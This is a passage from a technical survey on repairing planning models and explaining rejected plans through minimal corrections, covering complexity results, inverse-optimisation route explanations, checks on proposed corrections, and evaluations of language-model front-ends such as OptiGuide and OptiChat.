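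The exception in the table arises because the change can be enormous. A budget of a trillion takes only 13 digits to write, but a changed precondition may then list a trillion states. In the existential case, the algorithm can find these states one at a time as it generates the plan. In the universal case, it has to test all plans against the same changed preconditions, so it guesses and stores the whole list, which takes exponential time. It then calls a solver for NP problems on two very large yes-or-no questions.

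Sheng and Bercher (2026) point out in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* that nobody has shown the universal case to be this hard. In their own version, each change adds or removes one fact in an action's precondition or effects. The full list of changes then stays short, and the universal case is PSPACE-complete. They caution that this doesn't settle the other version, which uses different changes. Their measure also suits the delivery example better, since dropping the road requirement counts as one change.

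### Repairing the description

Sheng and Bercher work on model repair, which corrects errors in a planning model. Someone who writes the preconditions and effects of dozens of actions will probably get some wrong, and the planner may then reject plans that work in practice.

Lin and Bercher (2021), in *Change the World*, start from a plan that should be a solution but isn't one in the current model, and ask whether changing preconditions or effects can make it one. They also cover hierarchical planning, where the methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones may change too. Most versions are NP-complete and some are easy. The given plan keeps the problem below PSPACE, because checking a repair only requires stepping through that plan. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, also use plans that are known to fail, which the repaired model must reject.

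Sheng and Bercher replace lists of plans with patterns. In one pattern, a robot that has picked up a block may not pick up another until it has dropped the first. A repair may have to make every sequence that matches a given pattern work, or make none of them work. If the patterns limit the length of the sequences, both problems are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, like integer counterfactuals. Without the limit, they are PSPACE-complete. Symbolic planning therefore also has the extra level of complexity that separates finding a plan from ruling out all rivals, as long as the plans are limited in length.

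Gigante and colleagues argue that scenarios differ profoundly from repairs, since most of their scenario problems are PSPACE-complete and most earlier repair problems are NP-complete. The newer results weaken this argument, because repair becomes just as hard once the user can describe plans by patterns of any length.

The difference that matters to an operator is what the change refers to. Sheng and Bercher take their definition of model repair from a 2025 survey by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, who describe it as modifying a model until it satisfies given constraints. That definition would fit a correction equally well. But the constraints in a repair are evidence about the world, such as a log of actions that really took place, and the repair brings the model into line with them. A correction starts from a model that is already accurate, and somebody then has to change the world before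 the new plan will work. (Model reconciliation leaves both alone and changes what a person believes.)

Software can return the same change whether the planning task describes the world incorrectly or the world itself has to change. Suppose it reports that a plan would exist if there were a road from the coffee shop to the butchery. If the road exists but is missing from the map, the operator should update the map, and the truck can leave at once. Otherwise, updating the map would send the driver towards a road that doesn't exist. Similarly, a report that the plan would work if the driver were at the depot could mean that somebody must bring her there, or that she is already there and the database is out of date.

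The household robot's excuses already had this ambiguity. "There is no cup on the table" might be true, or the camera might have missed the cup. Göbelbecker and colleagues mention using excuses both to find errors in a description and to get help with a real obstacle. The planner can't distinguish these cases, so before acting on a proposed change, someone has to check whether it already holds in the world.

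### Making the expected route the shortest

On a road map or a floor plan, the route a user expected usually exists, and the planner rejected it because another was better. *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, by Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, uses inverse optimisation to find the smallest change to the map that would make the user's route optimal.

They use navigation meshes, which are common in computer games and robotics. A mesh divides the walkable area into polygons, each with a terrain type. In their tests, crossing easy terrain costs 1 per metre and crossing hard terrain, such as stairs, costs 8. The user draws the route she expected, and the program changes the terrain type of as few polygons as possible so that, for every rival route $p$,

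$$\sum_{j \in p'} d_j\, c_j \;\le\; \sum_{j \in p} d_j\, c_j,$$

where $p'$ is her route, $d_j$ is the length of segment $j$, and $c_j$ is the cost per metre of its terrain.

There are too many rival routes to list. One method uses duality to avoid listing them, which gives a single large mixed-integer program. The other is the cutting-plane loop used for integer models, starting with the planner's present route as the first rival. The loop is fast here because only polygons on the routes listed so far enter the calculation.

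Brandão and colleagues compared both methods with a search borrowed from model reconciliation, which changes one polygon at a time and tests each resulting map. They used a 4,935-node map of a university campus in Barcelona.

| Polygons to change | Loop | Single program | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 s | 77 s | 0.2 s |
| 14 | 0.5 s | 82 s | 2,950 s |
| 37 | 1.6 s | 84 s | over an hour |

The search is fastest when two changes are enough, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of changes. The loop took at most four rounds on each of the ten test questions. The times for the single program include building its 3,814 integer variables and 33,707 constraints.

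In the case with 14 changes, the polygons belong to two staircases, which would have to become easy terrain. In the case with 37, some areas on rival routes would also have to become hard, which is like telling a supplier that her competitors' products would have to get worse. The distinction between repair and correction matters again here. A game designer can relabel the terrain because the map defines the game world. For a robot on a real campus, relabelling a staircase as easy makes sense only if the label was wrong. If the label was right, the campus would need a physical change, such as a ramp. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* likewise combines inverse optimisation with shortest-path search to explain the routes of off-road robots.

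Some routes can't become the shortest under any labels, for instance because they make too long a detour. In the researchers' example, the last route the loop produced was closer to the user's drawn route than the original was. They suggest asking the user whether she meant that route and explaining it instead. Other questions have several equally small answers, such as the 37-polygon case, which has 22.

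Showing people every minimal change may not help them. In a study with 19 people who had used or developed planning software, participants guessed which of two routes was faster, then saw the correct answer with an explanation, six times per map. The median participant guessed right 80% of the time when the explanation was one minimal change, and 65% when it was either all the minimal changes or just the difference in cost. Only 12 or 13 people saw each kind of explanation, so chance could explain part of the gap. Brandão and colleagues suspect that the lists of up to 27 changes overwhelmed people.

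## Checking a correction and telling the operator about it

Before an operator cuts satellite 2's storage margin on a program's advice, the program should test the change on the full planning model, then report the result in words she can act on. Either step can introduce mistakes, even if the search for the cheapest correction was exact.

### Solving again, with and without the order

Khan checks a correction by solving the full model again with the rejected order forced in. Any resulting schedule must contain the order, so its presence doesn't show that the planner would choose it. If the search used a simplified model, the solve may find no schedule, which shows that the correction is wrong. If the search used the full model, the solve adds only the score, which Khan compares with the operator's threshold.

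To see whether the planner would choose A, the program has to solve without requiring A. That solve can return A even if an equally good schedule without A exists, so comparing the best score with A required and the best score with A forbidden is safer.

| Correction | Cost | Best score with A | Best score without A | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin cut | 20 | 3 | 6 | B |
| Margin cut, A at priority 2 | 35 | 6 | 6 | A or B |
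| Margin cut, A at priority 3 | 50 | 9 | 6 | A |
| Window 1 | 58 | 9 | 6 | A and B |

A request with several conditions takes one solve for each condition that a schedule could break. Solvers stop once they are within a small tolerance of the optimum, so a difference smaller than the tolerance counts as a tie.

A threshold test should use the original priorities, at which both of the schedules with a higher priority for A score only 3.

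The program can also test whether each change is larger than necessary. If it restores 0.1 GB of the margin it cut, A should no longer fit. If A still fits, the search missed a cheaper correction. Passing this test doesn't prove the correction is the cheapest, because a different set of changes may cost less.

Khan's tests of seven corrections took 1.2 seconds in total on the small test problem, so a program could run such tests before every answer. But the tests only compare one calculation with another, so they can't detect errors in the data that both use. If a ground station has withdrawn a slot that is still in the data, both the search and the test will treat it as available.

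### Why the cheapest correction has no room to spare

The cheapest correction normally allows exactly as much as the schedule needs. Cutting a margin by 0.25 GB can't be the cheapest way to free 0.2 GB, because restoring 0.05 GB would lower the cost by 5. Whenever a change can shrink gradually and costs less as it does, the solver reduces it until a rule prevents further reduction. Goerigk and colleagues prove a version of this for integer models, where the nearest successful setting usually makes some plan meet a constraint with equality.

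Any spare room in a correction is accidental. It can appear when a setting moves in large steps, or when a fixed charge gives the solver no reason to keep the change small. In the method for infeasible delivery routes by Li and colleagues, the simpler of the two repair strategies deliberately leaves no spare room. It sets each limit that a proposed route breaks to exactly the value the route uses.

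A correction on the edge fails if a number turns out slightly worse than planned. Suppose A's file is 1.9 GB instead of 1.8 GB. The margin cut of 0.2 GB leaves 1.8 GB of usable memory, so the planner rejects A again. To protect against this, one puts the larger file into the storage rule:

$$1.9\,x_2 \le 1.6 + \Delta_{\text{margin}}.$$

The cheapest correction is now a cut of 0.3 GB, which costs 30 instead of 20.

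| Largest file the correction must allow | Cheapest correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 GB | Cut the margin by 0.2 GB | 20 |
| 1.9 GB | Cut the margin by 0.3 GB | 30 |
| 2.1 GB | Cut the margin by 0.5 GB | 50 |
| More than 2.1 GB | Use window 1 | 58 |

If the operator rates the loss of A's picture at 100 on the same scale, the larger cut is worth the extra 10 when the chance of a file between 1.8 and 1.9 GB is above 10%.

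Exceeding a limit doesn't always cause damage. Satellite 2 has 2.6 GB free, so a 1.9 GB file would fit, but it would use 0.1 GB of the remaining 0.8 GB reserve. The operator could allow that on the day. She has no such choice if a ground contact ends before the satellite has sent the whole picture. Buffers are therefore more valuable for physical limits than for limits the operator sets herself.

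A correction with several parts fails if any one of them fails. The route through window 1 needs a forecast of at most 28% cloud and a ground station that provides the contact. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, the correction has an 81% chance of working. Raising the cloud limit from 28% to 33% would cost only 5 more, but the operator might then get a cloudier picture.

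Rounding can also make a correction too small. If the shortage is 0.234 GB, a message that recommends a cut of 0.2 GB is wrong. The program should round the change up and repeat the test with the rounded number.

### Other orders and later changes

The storage margin applies to satellite 2 as a whole, so once the operator has cut it, the planner can give the extra memory to any order and may choose one more valuable than A. Unless she also fixes A in the schedule, she may have given up part of her reserve for a different order.

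Forcing an order into the schedule can disturb more customers than necessary. In the earlier example of a satellite with 4 GB free, forcing in a 1 GB order displaced both existing orders and left a total score of 7. Keeping one of the existing orders would have given a total of 6. An operator who has promised both customers a picture might prefer to disappoint only one. For that operator, the program can solve the problem again, keeping as many existing orders as possible while still reaching a minimum total score.

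Corrections that work separately may not work together. Suppose another rejected order also needs 1.8 GB on satellite 2 before the next contact. The program reports to each customer's account manager that cutting the margin by 0.2 GB is enough, which is true for either order alone. Both orders together need 3.6 GB, and even giving up the whole margin would make only 2.6 GB available. If several people ask at once, the program should search for one correction that covers all their requests.

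Corrections also go out of date. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft planner that assigns servers to data centres and computes a new plan every hour. With a planner like that, a correction suggested at nine o'clock may fail at ten because demand has changed or somebody else has taken the capacity. Advice about priorities goes out of date especially quickly. At priority 3, A beats B by 9 to 6, but if B's customer pays for priority 2, B scores 12 and A drops out of the plan again.

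The simplest protection is to repeat the test with current data immediately before the operator acts. If the correction has several steps, she should take the least certain one first. For window 1, that means booking the contact before raising the cloud limit, so that she doesn't accept cloudier pictures if the booking fails.

It also helps to keep the model and data behind each answer, so that someone can repeat the calculation if a customer complains. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026), which builds optimisation models from conversations with a user, can save a model as a structured file. An ordinary program can then translate the file into code for any of five solvers, and the code reads its numbers from separate data files.

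### Putting the correction into words

Khan's sample answer says that an order "becomes schedulable" if the operator relaxes the cloud limit for one pass or adds a certain contact. The wording is accurate, but a busy reader could easily take "schedulable" to mean "scheduled". For order A, a message could avoid this misunderstanding as follows:

> Order A fits into window 2 if you cut satellite 2's storage margin from 1.0 GB to 0.8 GB. Order B then drops out, and the schedule's score falls from 6 to 3. The planner will not choose A by itself, so you also have to lock A into the schedule. The file must not exceed 1.8 GB. You can keep both orders if you raise the cloud limit for window 1 to 28% and add a ground contact for satellite 1.

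A fixed template could produce all of this from the solver's numbers.

The word "must" needs similar care, because a minimal correction shows that a change is sufficient, but the change is necessary only if nothing else works. In a sample answer from *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025), the user "must" raise one facility's production capacity by at least 50 units to make the model feasible. It would be false to tell A's operator that she must cut the margin, because she could use window 1 instead.

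Khan allows software to rephrase or reorder the solver's explanation, but not to add claims to it. A template follows this rule automatically. A language model allows more flexible wording, but someone then has to check that it hasn't added or lost anything.

### A language model in front of the solver

Language models are more useful for understanding the question, because operators ask in their own words and a solver accepts only formal rules. In several systems, a language model translates the question and phrases the answer, while a solver does the calculation.

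OptiGuide, which Li and colleagues built for Microsoft's server planner, works this way. If a planner asks what would happen without shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2, the software sends the question to a language model with sample questions and their code. The language model writes a line of code that sets those shipments to zero. A safeguard checks the code and sends it back for repair if it fails. The solver computes the new plan, and the language model describes how it differs from the old one.

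The user chooses the change and the system calculates its consequences, which is the reverse of searching for a correction. An operator could look for a correction by trying different changes, but she wouldn't know whether a cheaper one existed.

The 2025 version of OptiChat, the chatbot that suggests repairs for infeasible models, comes closer. When a user asks how much the production capacities would have to change, the language model selects a ready-made function that adds slack variables to the capacities and minimises their sum. The result is the correction with the smallest total change, with every unit weighted equally.

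In the infeasible-routing method by Li and colleagues, a language model instead writes a program once the search has produced its range of compromise routes. The program works out which limits would have to change to allow each route and turns the result into a suggestion.

OptiGuide passes the solver's results, including costs and parts of the plan, to the language model for wording, although its designers say that confidential data never reach the model. For order A, the results would reveal that another customer's order drops out.

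### How often the translation fails

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five kinds of planning problem. They grouped similar questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30, and counted a set as passed only if every answer was right. With ten sample questions in the prompt, GPT-4 passed 93% of the sets when the samples came from the same set, and up to 84% when they came from other sets. Without samples, it passed 59%.

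Some of the remaining errors are hard to notice because the code runs but answers the wrong question. A question can also be ambiguous. Someone who asks to deliver servers "fifteen days earlier" may mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline.

Two translations can also agree in one case and differ in another. The test accepts both a rule that forbids a shipment and a shipping price of 10 billion, because they lead to the same plan. If no other route existed, the rule would make the model infeasible, but the price would produce a plan that used the forbidden route. The operator would then be told that her request was possible at an absurd cost, when it was impossible.

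Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, report about 90% accuracy for the system in use at Microsoft. The system supports only the most common questions and shows users which kinds it can answer. They estimate that it has cut the time planners spend investigating server assignments by around 23%, but don't explain how they arrived at the figure.

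Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 optimisation models. GPT-4.1 and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, each got 35 of the 39 questions about restoring feasibility right (89.7%). An answer counted as right if the model called the correct function with the correct arguments. The test therefore measured how well the models translated questions into function calls, not whether an operator would find the suggested change useful.

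Most of the difference came from the ready-made functions. Without them, the language models had to write all the code themselves, and GPT-4.1 got none of these questions right while o3 got a third. The models tended to write rough procedures that didn't find the smallest change. For questions about why the plan lacks something, OptiChat always relies on generated code, and accuracy was 62% with GPT-4.1 and 78% with o3.

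o3 made fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1, but they were harder to spot. Nearly half of GPT-4.1's errors were invalid code or function calls, which cause an error message. 65% of o3's were logic errors, in which the request is valid but doesn't match what the user meant. For example, if the operator asks about satellite 2's margin and the software relaxes satellite 1's, she gets a plausible number for the wrong satellite. The software can reduce this risk by telling her in plain words which setting it changed and what it required of the plan.

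These tests used older language models, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. But a stronger model still can't determine which of three dates a user meant. ORPilot handles unclear descriptions by asking one question at a time until the problem is fully specified. It has to be thorough because its language model writes the whole optimisation model, which is riskier than translating questions about an existing one. Xie reports 75% accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a benchmark of industrial problems.

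Li and colleagues checked 100 suggestions for infeasible routes by hand. Moving each broken limit to the route's value gave correct suggestions more often than a more elaborate strategy based on inverse optimisation. They also report that their method outperforms OptiChat, but their measure gives higher scores to short routes and a wide choice of compromises, while OptiChat returns a single repair without considering route length.

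### When the question contains a false assumption

Someone who asks why a plan lacks something usually assumes there is a reason, and a language model that answers directly can give a false one. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that had put a programming course in a student's second semester. They gave GPT-4o the plan and the data and asked why the course was not in the third. It replied that this would violate the prerequisites of other courses, but the third semester was allowed and gave an equally good plan.

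The researchers' own system avoids this error because its solver first looks for an equally good plan with the course in the third semester. It finds one, so there is no conflict to explain, and the system tells the student that her alternative is just as good. The researchers report this one example and don't say how often language models make the mistake.

Requests for corrections contain similar assumptions. An operator might ask how far she has to raise A's priority, even though no priority helps while the storage margin is in place. Before giving a number, the software should test whether changing that setting can make any difference.

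If there is a conflict, the system turns it into a graph of reasons, which GPT-4o puts into words. Lera-Leri and colleagues compared this with giving GPT-4o a plain list of the same constraints.

| | Reasons mentioned, with graph | Reasons mentioned, with list |
|---|---|---|
| Degree plans | 84% | 64% |
| Project schedules | 85% | 69% |

With fewer than five reasons, the list worked as well as the graph. The gap appeared in longer explanations.

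Even with the graph, the explanations left out about one reason in six. If an explanation for A mentions the cloud limit but not the storage margin, the customer will think that accepting a cloudier picture is enough. A program could check the text against the list of constraints and request a new version if any constraint is missing.

The explanations were also hard to read. Those for degree plans would require about 21 years of schooling to read, by a standard formula's estimate, but their readers are bachelor's students. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on students.

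### What studies with users have found

Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, tested how long an explanation of a schedule should be. They recruited 130 people online and excluded three who failed attention checks. Participants read about four people arranging two meetings and saw two explanations of why the proposed times were better than an alternative, one citing more people's preferences than the other.

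| Comparison | Found the shorter one easier | Would give the shorter one to others |
|---|---|---|
| Two preferences or three | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Two preferences or four | 81.0% | 77.8% |

The study measured what people preferred, not what they understood, and it used a single scenario.

The shorter explanations were still logically sufficient. If the present schedule costs 2 and a single clash in the alternative already costs 3, the explanation can leave out the alternative's other costs. A correction can't always be shortened this way. The route through window 1 works only with both changes, so a message has to name both. Software can instead shorten the message by leaving out background reasons or showing fewer alternatives.

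In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) asked 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities, to improve schedules that assign jobs to workers. Each participant solved half of the problems by hand and half with a tool that points out violated rules and possible improvements.

Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly by hand and 74% with the tool. The median time per question fell from 368 to 71 seconds. The tool also calculated costs and drew charts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations. A schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, which probably favoured people who used the tool. Only about half of the participants reached the last question.

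Participants did worst on a problem in which a job needed two instruments that belonged to different workers, and only 29% found a correct schedule. They needed to move one of the instruments, but the tool kept suggesting that they move the job. The tool searched among the wrong changes, as a correction program would if its change space left out the setting that matters.

No user study seems to have tested minimal corrections for rejected plans. The closest is the route-planning study by Brandão and colleagues, in which 19 people saw minimal changes to a map and had to guess which route was faster, rather than get a rejected plan accepted. In the loan study by Choudhury and colleagues, people chose between changes to an imaginary application. The 29 experts in the OptiChat study by Chen and colleagues wrote the test questions and model answers, but did not try out the system as operators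 would.

Khan also says that mission operators still need to test whether such explanations are useful in practice. Researchers could show some operators only the conflict behind a rejection and show others a tested correction with its side effects. They could then compare how often the order ends up in the schedule, how large the changes are and which other orders drop out.
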